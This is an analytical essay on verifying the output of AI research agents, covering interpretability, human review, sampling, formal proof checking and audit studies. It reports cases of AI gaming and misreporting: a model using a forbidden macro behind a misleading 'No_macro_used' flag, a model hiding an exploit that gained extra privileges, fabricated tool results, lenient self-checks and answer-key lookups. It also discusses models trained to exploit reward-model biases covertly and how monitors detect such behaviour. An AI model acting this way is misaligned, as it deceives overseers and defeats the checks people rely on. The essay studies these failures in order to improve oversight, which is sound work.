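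Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. So an auditor shouldn't expect a complete list of what a model believes about Protein P any time soon. The tools can provide leads, such as a sign that the model distrusts a dataset, which someone then has to confirm by other means. These leads may be less valuable than they look. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the 491 case, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

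### Correcting the weights

If an auditor establishes that a model has learned something false about P, writing the correction into the memory store may be enough, but the Wilson example shows how this could fail. The alternative is to change the weights.

Knowledge editing changes a few of them directly. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat part of a layer as a lookup table. A matrix *W* turns a vector *k*, which stands for a subject, into a vector that leads to the model's answer. To get a different answer, the edited matrix *W′* has to turn *k* into a new vector *v*. The smallest change that does this is

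*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying both sides by *k* gives *W′k* = *v*, as required. The actual method adjusts this formula to disturb other stored facts as little as possible.

The formula also suggests why an edit may not change related beliefs. The edit changes what the model retrieves for *k* and for vectors that resemble *k*. If the model has separately learned that "old cells lack P" and retrieves this with a very different vector, the edit doesn't change that belief. The model could then deny that P falls with age and still plan an experiment on the assumption that it does.

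Fine-tuning on documents is a broader approach, in which researchers have a language model write many articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the new fact as true, then train a model further on these texts. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with knowledge editing and with stating the fact in the prompt. They tested whether the new belief affected the model's answers to related questions, such as estimates several logical steps away, and whether it survived when someone challenged the model or told it to scrutinise its own answer. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the belief like its genuine knowledge.

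Prompting and direct editing did not implant facts deeply. Training on documents often did, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained brittle, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. A correction to one protein's behaviour contradicts little else, so training might well implant it deeply. Training might also implant an error this way, since the method works on false statements too.

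A 2026 experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how far such a false fact can spread. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. NLA descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study even when the prompt was general, such as "What is your hidden goal?" The NLA's own training texts did not mention the study. An NLA trained at a later layer did not produce terms related to the scoring systems, so an auditor who looked only there could have missed the cause.

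An auditor could use the same kind of tool to check a correction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained for one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in the variance it explains, so the auditor could compare descriptions from before and after the change. But many research groups use a model through a company's interface and can't change its weights. They can only put the correction in the store or the prompt, rerun the next step several times, and see whether the system's proposals change.

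### Whether a finding needs a view of the internals

Reading a model's beliefs is difficult, but Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that science doesn't need to do it. She uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, and justification, how others establish that it holds. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but chemists accepted it because of the evidence. Similarly, neural networks at DeepMind found patterns in knot theory that nobody could fully explain, and mathematicians then proved the resulting theorems.

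Mo accepts that opaque reasoning by people is tolerated partly because others can question them and punish misconduct. AI agents have no reputation to lose, so she wants to replace these safeguards with automatic records of the agents' work and human review that becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way current agents produce scientific knowledge can't justify it. Both positions can be right, because if another laboratory measures P in new mice and finds the same decline, it no longer matters how the agent arrived at the claim.

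Mo's argument holds only if the evidence reaches the person who checks it, and an AI system can select or withhold evidence. She cites Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), who studied two AI research systems and found faults such as choosing favourable benchmarks and selecting results after the fact. The faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them.

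Some cases look more deliberate. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and added a variable called `No_macro_used=True`. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model meant to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing mention a separate case in which an early version of the same model built an exploit to gain extra computer privileges and then removed the evidence.

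Neither case clearly defeats Mo's argument. Anyone who read the script would have found the macro without the NLA, and a log that the model could not alter would have preserved traces of the exploit. The NLA added information about the apparent motive, which matters for deciding whether to trust the model.

Her argument is weaker when the missing evidence never existed. An agent that expects an experiment to refute its hypothesis can simply not run it, and the log will look the same as if the agent had never thought of it. An agent might also notice that notebook 14 reads missing values as zeros and say nothing. A person who opens the notebook can find the mistake without knowing what the agent noticed. But a person who checks only 20 of 100 claims has to rely on the agent's honesty for the other 80, where knowing what it had left out would be very useful. Bazzani and Mossing tried to detect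 something similar. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool, kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so, and looked in the NLA descriptions for signs that it knew. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", but the scores varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

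## What a human check needs in order to be meaningful

Many AI systems require a person's approval before their work goes further. That approval is a real check, rather than a signature at the end of an automated process, only if the person would have decided differently had the work been wrong.

Suppose a fifth of the claims in a set of reports are wrong, about the share that scientists found in Kosmos reports. A reviewer who approves 98% of claims, whether right or wrong, leaves that share unchanged among the approved claims. A reviewer who approves 98% of the right claims but rejects half of the wrong ones lowers it to about 11%. The paperwork looks the same in both cases. A signature can establish who is accountable for a report, but the first reviewer's signature is no evidence that the report is true.

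### Information, time, competence, authority and independence

To find the mistake in notebook 14, a reviewer needs the notebook and the raw data as well as the report on Protein P. The reviewer also needs the failed analyses, to judge whether a significant result was one of many attempts. Developers often don't release enough for this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public record of 24 research systems. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

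Sometimes a reviewer lacks the hardware to run the check. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of computer-checkable proof that its AI had written, but his machine ran out of memory. As he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

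A reviewer also needs time. Half an hour for a report with 100 claims leaves 18 seconds for each. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related problem called approval fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission to continue so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving.

Competence is harder to judge than time, because checking one claim may require several kinds of expertise. A biologist who doesn't read code could miss the line in notebook 14 that turns missing values into zeros, while a programmer could see it and not realise that a protein level of exactly zero is implausible. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. They take this from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which describes how operators of automated systems lose practice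 and are least prepared when they have to step in. They propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.

A reviewer needs the authority to stop a report or correct an entry. Otherwise, they could find a mistake but be unable to act on it. A correction must also reach the claims that depend on the entry. Formal authority can still be useless, for instance if the reviewer's own project needs the result. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody who benefits from an output should oversee it, and that organisations drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

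Finally, the reviewer needs some evidence that doesn't come from the system's own account. According to the same paper, experienced software developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. A reviewer who is convinced by an agent's summary of notebook 14 has checked the summary but not the notebook. One solution is to give the reviewer the dataset and the question, and show the agent's answer only after the reviewer has written down their own.

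### What 17 scientists want to check

In November 2026 the research institute Ai2 published interviews with 17 scientists about what they would need before trusting AI agents with their own studies. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* groups their answers into five dimensions of trust: validation (verifying results), privacy (protecting sensitive data), objectivity (recognising bias), accountability (knowing who is responsible for a finding) and transparency (seeing how an agent reached its results).

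Several users already compare AI answers with the original publications. They worried that a tool might retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis, which a reader can't detect by checking its citations, so they wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method, and which files it had opened. Ai2 suggests testing agents on these points, for example with a literature review in which some of the evidence conflicts, but has not yet built the tests.

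The scientists disagreed about what to delegate to AI. One biologist would not use it to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. An early-career biologist limited AI use to learn skills they would later teach. All 17 scientists work in the United States and came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents*, Ai2 called the study exploratory and not a survey of scientific opinion.

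Four of the five dimensions are mostly about the agent and its records, so a system could satisfy those four and still leave a reviewer with 18 seconds per claim. Scientists may also be comfortable with features that don't help them find errors. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), participants were willing to rely on an agent when it cited sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people treated the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

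### Errors that people could have caught

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong and the person could have noticed the error. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a correct suggestion, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time and the most experienced about 82%. With a wrong suggestion, these figures fell to 20% and 46%, so even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

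Explanations may not help people much in catching a model's errors. In a randomised study the same year, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

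Both studies involved one patient at a time, so the effect may be larger or smaller for someone reviewing a 12-hour research run. The direction of the effect is still a good reason not to assume that a person who could catch an error will catch it.

An organisation can measure what share of errors a reviewer catches by planting known errors in the output. Suppose it plants 20 and the reviewer finds 12 of them, along with six real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches 60%, so there were probably about ten real errors and about four are left. Real errors are likely to be harder to find, so four would be an underestimate. The planted errors have to stay out of the knowledge state, or the agents may start building on them.

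Another warning sign is that review time keeps falling while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking this, but they warn that doing so amounts to workplace surveillance and that reviewers may change how they work to score well on the measure. They also see a risk in training a system on approvals, because tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and the system learns to produce more of it.

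### What a random sample can show

No one can check every claim in a large knowledge state, but a person can check a random sample. If a share *e* of the claims is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen claim is right is 1 − *e*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The sample therefore contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The table shows how many claims a reviewer has to check for this to reach 95%, and how long that takes at ten minutes per claim.

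| Share of claims that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding an error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 2 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

Errors therefore take more checks to find as a system gets better. The figures in the table also depend on the reviewer recognising every wrong claim in the sample. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who misses half of them needs 598 checks instead of 299.

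For a single report, the formula is slightly inaccurate because the reviewer never draws the same claim twice. If one of 100 claims is wrong, the reviewer has to check 95 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

The way the reviewer draws the sample also matters. In a set of 100 reports with 100 claims each, a faulty dataset might make every claim in one report wrong while the other reports have no errors. A reviewer who draws 299 claims at random from the whole set still has about a 95% chance of finding an error. Checking three whole reports involves about the same number of claims and takes less effort, since the claims in a report share their background, but the chance of including the faulty report is only 3%.

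Correcting the errors found in a sample also leaves most of the errors in place. A sample of 299 from those 10,000 claims would contain, on average, about three of the 100 wrong ones. If the reviewer corrects only those three, 97 remain and the error rate falls from 1% to 0.97%. The sample is useful mainly because it prompts further work, such as tracing each error to its cause and withdrawing whatever depended on it. If all three errors came from the same faulty dataset, correcting it could fix all 100.

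If the reviewer finds no errors in a random sample of 299 claims, the error rate is probably below 1%, but dozens of the 10,000 claims could still be wrong. Random sampling also gives every claim the same weight, though an error that 50 other claims depend on does far more damage than one in a footnote.

### Will output outgrow checking by a factor of 30,000?

Mo calls the distance between scientific output and people's ability to verify it the "verification gap", and projects that it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. She starts from a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the length of the tasks agents can complete with 50% reliability had been doubling every seven months, and every four months in 2024–2025. At those rates, it would double about 8.6 or 15 times in five years. Mo rounds 8.6 down to 8, which gives her range, since 2⁸ is 256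 and 2¹⁵ is 32,768.

The projection holds human checking capacity constant. If better tools and more reviewers doubled that capacity every two years, it would grow 5.7-fold in five years, and the gap would still grow by a factor of about 45 to 5,800. Checking would have to improve as fast as the agents do to keep the gap from growing.

The estimate is weaker in using task length to measure output. An agent that completes a month-long project instead of a day-long one may still deliver one report with 100 claims, each with more work behind it. But a laboratory can also run a thousand agents at once, which task length doesn't capture, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Many outputs also never need a check because nobody uses them. Mo calls this a simple extrapolation, and it is more useful as a warning against leaving review unchanged than as a forecast.

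In much of science, testing a claim takes even longer than reading about it. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Google's Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation within two days, as its top-ranked hypothesis, but the team's unpublished experiments were what showed it was right. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) presents this as the general pattern, in which ideas become easy to produce while tests stay slow and expensive. Automated laboratories would speed up testing in some fields, but cells would still need time to grow.

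### Which claims a person should see

Mo proposes to address the gap by reviewing claims at three depths. Automatic checks cover consistency, format and basic statistics. People then inspect random samples and anything the checks flagged. A person fully reviews high-stakes claims. Mo would also have the system stop for human review when it moves from exploring to testing hypotheses, when its confidence drops, when it has used a set amount of computing time, or when its results look unusual.

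She doesn't say which event should lead to which depth of review, but the earlier examples suggest an arrangement:

| Review | When it should happen |
|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Whenever an agent adds or changes an entry |
| Random sample | At every change of stage and after a set amount of work, even if nothing looks wrong |
| Full review | Before a claim leaves the system or leads to an irreversible action, when many other claims depend on it, or when a sample finds an error with an unclear cause |

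Notebook 14 shows why the sample should include claims that nothing has flagged. Its code runs, the agent is confident, and a decline in Protein P is what the literature predicts, so nothing flags the claim. Confidence is a particularly poor trigger for review because it comes from the system itself. A person would check the claim only by chance or because other claims depend on it.

The checking a claim needs also depends on the kind of claim. In another post, Ai2 reports that work people already know how to do, such as searching records, is relatively easy to verify, but a suggested new mechanism often needs further analysis and replication. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research* is stricter, and tells Harvard researchers to treat the results of any fully autonomous run as leads to verify.

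Mo would allow lighter review for agents that have done well in a field. This saves time, but a good record applies only to one model on one kind of problem. If the developer replaces the model, reviewers should go back to checking larger samples.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

In one recent case, people made an impossibly large checking task manageable. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all.

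A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that applies the rules of logic, had checked every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively in this way, down to the foundations. People were left to check the statement, the definitions, the axioms and the checker.

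The statement, which fits on a few lines, is that wherever the zeta function is zero, the real part of the input is 1/2, except at the negative even numbers. It also excludes the input 1, where the function needs a special definition. The statement and its definitions were already in Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted them. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded the statement to suit the proof. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in the 17 million lines exactly matched the one in Mathlib.

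This step is often harder. Buzzard's post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. He also counted around 38 of 290 OpenAI results whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

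A proof can also assume what it should prove, so someone has to look at the axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that this proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but published the files and instructions so others can repeat them without relying on Claude. One of the independent checkers takes less than four minutes on a large machine.

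The remaining risk was the checker itself. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but according to the release notes from Lean (2026), one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. For the Riemann proof, the communities used several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, if set theory is sound.

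Together, these checks are about as strong as human validation gets. They establish that the theorem is true, but they don't explain why. KIberblick noted two days after the release that nobody had yet understood the proof. A week before the proof appeared, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman wrote about Lean proofs in general in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes them, but says this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the argument himself.

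### Why biology has no Lean

King (2026) explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that proof establishes mathematical claims, while physical experiments establish empirical ones. A valid Lean proof that the code in notebook 14 correctly averages every column of numbers it receives would still leave the zeros in the column.

The Riemann proof needs three axioms. The claim that Protein P falls with age assumes that each mouse's age was labeled correctly, that the test responded to P and not to a similar protein, that the samples didn't degrade in the freezer, and that values were missing only for reasons unrelated to age. A reviewer can't be sure that such a list is complete. Even if every assumption holds, the data only make the claim more probable, whereas a valid proof establishes its theorem.

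Someone therefore has to run laboratory tests, and the results can surprise an expert. Gary Peltz at Stanford chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Reading the arguments for all five drugs more carefully might not have revealed this.

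Experiments also need checking. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them, as Ding and colleagues note in their survey of research agents. Although the robots had carried out real experiments, people still had to check whether the measurements supported the system's claims.

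## How many errors people and audit agents find

Researchers have measured both how often an AI research system's claims are wrong and how many of the wrong claims a checker catches. Experts can estimate the error rate by redoing part of the work. To measure the catch rate, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually insert the errors themselves.

### Kosmos: 81 of 102 statements

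Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports that they considered representative. They sorted the statements by whether each came from a data analysis, from the literature, or from a synthesis that interprets the two together. Experts then judged each statement without seeing Kosmos's code or citations, so they had to run their own analysis or search the literature themselves. The published percentages fit these counts:

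| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The accuracy of synthesis statements could be from well below 50% to nearly as high as that of the literature statements. The gap between synthesis and data analysis is probably real, though, because a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if both were equally accurate. These calculations treat the statements as independent, but they all come from three reports, where one bad dataset could make many statements wrong at once, so the real uncertainty is larger.

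At this error rate, a discovery narrative with 25 claims contains about five wrong ones. The errors are more likely to be in the interpretations, the part of a report most readers want. The evaluators noted that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims, and Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

The procedure may have raised the score a little. When an expert answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear or incomplete, the researchers clarified it or added information and asked for a definite verdict. Readers of the original report wouldn't get that help. The abstract calls the evaluators independent, but the paper credits ten co-authors, including one at Edison, with evaluating Kosmos's output and doesn't specify who judged the 102 statements.

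Hiding the code made the experts' verdicts more independent, but it also meant they tested whether a statement was true, not whether Kosmos had good evidence for it. The claim that Protein P falls with age would have passed without anyone opening notebook 14, because other laboratories have confirmed it.

For two of the discoveries, Edison also had its own data analysis agent test the main claims on the original data and on other datasets. Its results supported the claims in 24 of 25 runs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same kind of agent had produced the claims and most of the prompts included the expected result.

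### Would random genes have done as well?

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology against chance by repeating the analysis for each one with thousands of randomly chosen genes.

Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes before irradiation predicts how strongly a cell line responds to it. Across four cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, and 76% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong in either direction. These data don't refute the hypothesis, though Nusrat and Nusrat call it false. With only four cell lines, even a perfect correlation would arise by chance 8% of the time (2 of the 24 possible orders), so the data could hardly have confirmed the hypothesis either.

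Kosmos had also picked out the gene *CDO1*, whose activity predicted the response of a group of other genes in 16 breast cancer cell lines. The correlation was 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched, and Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a well-supported discovery. However, the test used the same data as Kosmos, and at that rate 39 in 10,000 genes would match the correlation. If Kosmos found *CDO1* by searching thousands of genes, it was bound to find some correlation this strong. A second gene that Kosmos had proposed for a related role, *OGT*, did no better than chance.

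The third hypothesis was that a 12-gene score predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. The score ranked 248 patients better than 98% of random 12-gene scores did, but its effect size was ordinary, so Nusrat and Nusrat consider the hypothesis uncertain.

Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but the test catches a kind of error that reproducing a number misses. An expert who reran the first analysis and got −0.40 could mark that number as accurate, even though it means almost nothing.

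### Inserted errors and the audit agent's score

DiscoveryAgent, the research system that can roll back to saved checkpoints, also lets a scientist choose the next hypothesis between rounds. It includes audit agents, AI agents that examine the saved record but do not help produce the research. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into claims to see how many of the errors audit agents would find.

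The researchers first gave the same task, classifying variable stars, to DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent. They extracted 50 claims from each final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of 25. Some alterations changed a number or inflated an effect, and others removed a stated limitation or described a validation step that never happened. An auditor then received the 50 claims and the system's files, and labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Claude models had inserted the errors, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 models as auditors.

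The score combines precision *P*, the share of flagged claims that really were altered, and recall *R*, the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The strongest auditor averaged an F1 of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records, where half of the 50 claims had been altered. For comparison, an auditor that flagged 25 claims, 24 of them correctly, would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.96, and one that flagged all 50 would have an F1 of 0.67. When the strongest auditor had only the report, its score fell to 0.27, so it clearly depended on the records.

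Flags would be less reliable in a real report, where fewer than half of the claims are wrong. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 4% of right ones. If 20% of the claims are wrong, about 86% of its flags are correct. If 1% of the claims are wrong, only about 20% of the flags are correct, and a person has to sort through the rest.

The auditors did worse on the other two systems' files. In one claim from the Kosmos report, the researchers had changed the share of the data with measurements in a colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only 3 of 6 auditors noticed, because the relevant summary only referred to another output that contained the true value. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was spread across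 separate experiments.

DiscoveryAgent's developers ran this comparison themselves, on a single task, with records in a format they had designed for auditing. To check whether the alterations to the other reports were harder to spot, they had language models rate the difficulty without knowing which system each claim came from. DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained at the difficulty levels the systems had in common.

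A bigger limitation is that every inserted error contradicted the record, so the auditor only had to find the recorded value and compare it with the claim. A claim that accurately repeats a faulty record, such as notebook 14, would pass. Queen and colleagues say that their test doesn't measure scientific correctness.

Audit agents also found some mistakes in the research itself. One traced suspicious predictions to a round in which DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was not supposed to see. Another audit showed that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so that all genes starting with *CD* counted as relatives. Nobody knows how many such mistakes the audits missed, so their catch rate can't be calculated.

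### Fourteen times as many errors, or nine

Queen and colleagues also ran a small study with human reviewers. They inserted 36 errors into an AI-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations, leaving out errors that were obvious or nearly impossible to find in the time available. Eight people had one hour each to review the paper. Four had the paper and the code, and were not allowed to use AI tools. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

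| | With audit agent | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported by the group | 33 | 21 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 14 (42.4%) | 1 (4.8%) |
| Inserted errors found per person | 3.50 | 0.25 |

The abstract reports that reviewers with audit agents found 14 times as many errors per person as reviewers without them (3.50 versus 0.25). Elsewhere, the paper reports a ninefold advantage in the share of findings that matched an inserted error (42.4% versus 4.8%). Both ratios depend on the only error found by the group without audit agents. If one more of that group's 21 findings had matched a different inserted error, the ratios would have been 7 and about 4.5.

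The advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The study also can't separate the effect of the checkpoints from the effect of having any AI help. Reviewers with the code and an ordinary coding assistant might have done just as well.

Even with an audit agent, the reviewers found on average only about one in ten of the errors. Together, the four reviewers found at most 14 of the 36, so they missed at least 22. Their other 19 findings may have been real problems with the paper or false alarms.

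This is far below what the audit agent achieved alone on the star claims. The two tests used different papers and errors, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference in tasks probably matters too. The agent had to give a verdict on each of 50 separate claims, while the reviewers had a whole paper and had to decide where to look. Splitting a report into claims before checking it may help find errors as much as using a better checker would.

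### 135 papers and one judge

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at complete papers instead of single claims. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former researchers at US national laboratories, contributed 15 open problems. Each problem was an unpublished follow-up to the scientist's own work and came with the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents then wrote a paper on each problem and submitted it with their code and logs. The agents' instructions included all the conditions the researchers would use to judge the papers.

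Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, only one was complete, and none met every condition. In 90 cases the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not done.

A single failed item is enough to fail a paper, which partly explains why the result looks so much worse than the Kosmos one. If 99% of an agent's claims were right and errors were independent, only 37% of its papers with 100 claims would be free of errors. But this strict rule doesn't explain most of the failures. When Lee and colleagues required papers to satisfy only 90% of the integrity items, 104 of the 135 still failed.

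The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants and did best. It passed its own papers on integrity 11 times out of 15. It passed GPT-5.6 Sol's papers 6 times and Claude Opus 5.5's 4 times, and never passed the other six agents' papers. It graded every paper four times, and an item passed only if at least three verdicts were positive. This reduces random errors but not consistent ones, which could include a bias toward work that resembles its own.

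Favouritism can't explain the main result, because GPT-6 Astra's own papers all failed too. It could affect the ranking, but the ranking has some independent support. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a program to match numbers in papers with result files, on what appears to be the same set of papers. They also found GPT-6 Astra's numbers the easiest to trace.

A judge that is too harsh would inflate the count of 114. If the integrity check had 20 items and the judge wrongly failed 1% of them, about 18% of flawless papers would fail. The observed rate is far higher, so most of the failures are probably real, but 114 is not an exact count. Lee and colleagues call these papers "not honest", which is too strong for some of them, since a mismatch between a paper and its code may be carelessness.

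The researchers read the logs of 64 submissions themselves and found overly lenient self-checks in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four methods in two settings each, but its launch script included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, and copied the list of experiments from the launch script. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent also relied on this result in its later reviews.

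Missing records were even more common than false claims. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files were inadequate. For example, some lacked a training log for each run or a plan dated before the experiments. An outside auditor would have had trouble checking these papers even if everything in them were true.

### Referees who read and checkers who run the code

In *A Society of AI Scientists*, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 agents do research for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories run by people. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, the agents wrote 936 studies and discussed them in chat rooms they had created. The agents also reviewed each other's work, and Maier (2026) summarizes how those reviews went in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

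In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews at about four cents each. Its usual referees were language models that read only the text of a study. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the agents had disclosed the limitation when they revised. An objection was therefore only 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one. It should have raised an editor's estimate that a draft was broken from 50% to only 52%.

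While the referees were briefly unavailable, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found mismatches between the code and the claims in all three. One study's program for verifying answers looked them up in the answer key, and another's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor warned the other agents. One of them then checked its own paper, found that answers from the benchmark had leaked into its experiment, and withdrew the paper. Its method had scored 91.7% with the leak and 64.6% without it.

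Three submissions are too few to estimate a catch rate, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 tests of major criticisms (49%) and 24 of the 120 tests of minor ones (20%). The criticisms were useful as suggestions for what to test, but nobody could tell from the text alone which major ones would overturn a headline conclusion. These percentages are not the share of studies with wrong conclusions, because several criticisms may have concerned the same study, and criticisms that can be turned into scripts may not be typical.

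Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance. The rigour is less certain than this suggests. Two Gemini models judged the comparison with human papers that Maier describes, and they read only the text. The agents' overall advantage in that comparison came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. In the same project, researchers tested 21 text-only judge set-ups, and all of them failed a basic check with scrambled text.

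### Working files and interpretation

The error counts from these studies can't be ranked against each other because some count statements and others count inserted errors, whole papers or criticisms. Comparisons within a study, where the same checker worked with and without the files, are more useful. Queen and colleagues' auditor went from 0.27 to 0.965 when it could open the records. In the agents' journal, running scripts on the data separated the fatal criticisms from the harmless ones, which reading had not done.

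Access to files is not enough if reviewers cannot find the errors in them. The four reviewers without an audit agent had all the code behind the paper, and in an hour each they found one error between them.

Findings can be misinterpreted even when they can be reproduced from the saved files. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, agents reproduced every headline finding they recomputed from the saved outputs. Yet of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Some agents also plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance, a mistake that recomputing the plot would not have revealed because the curve would have been the same.

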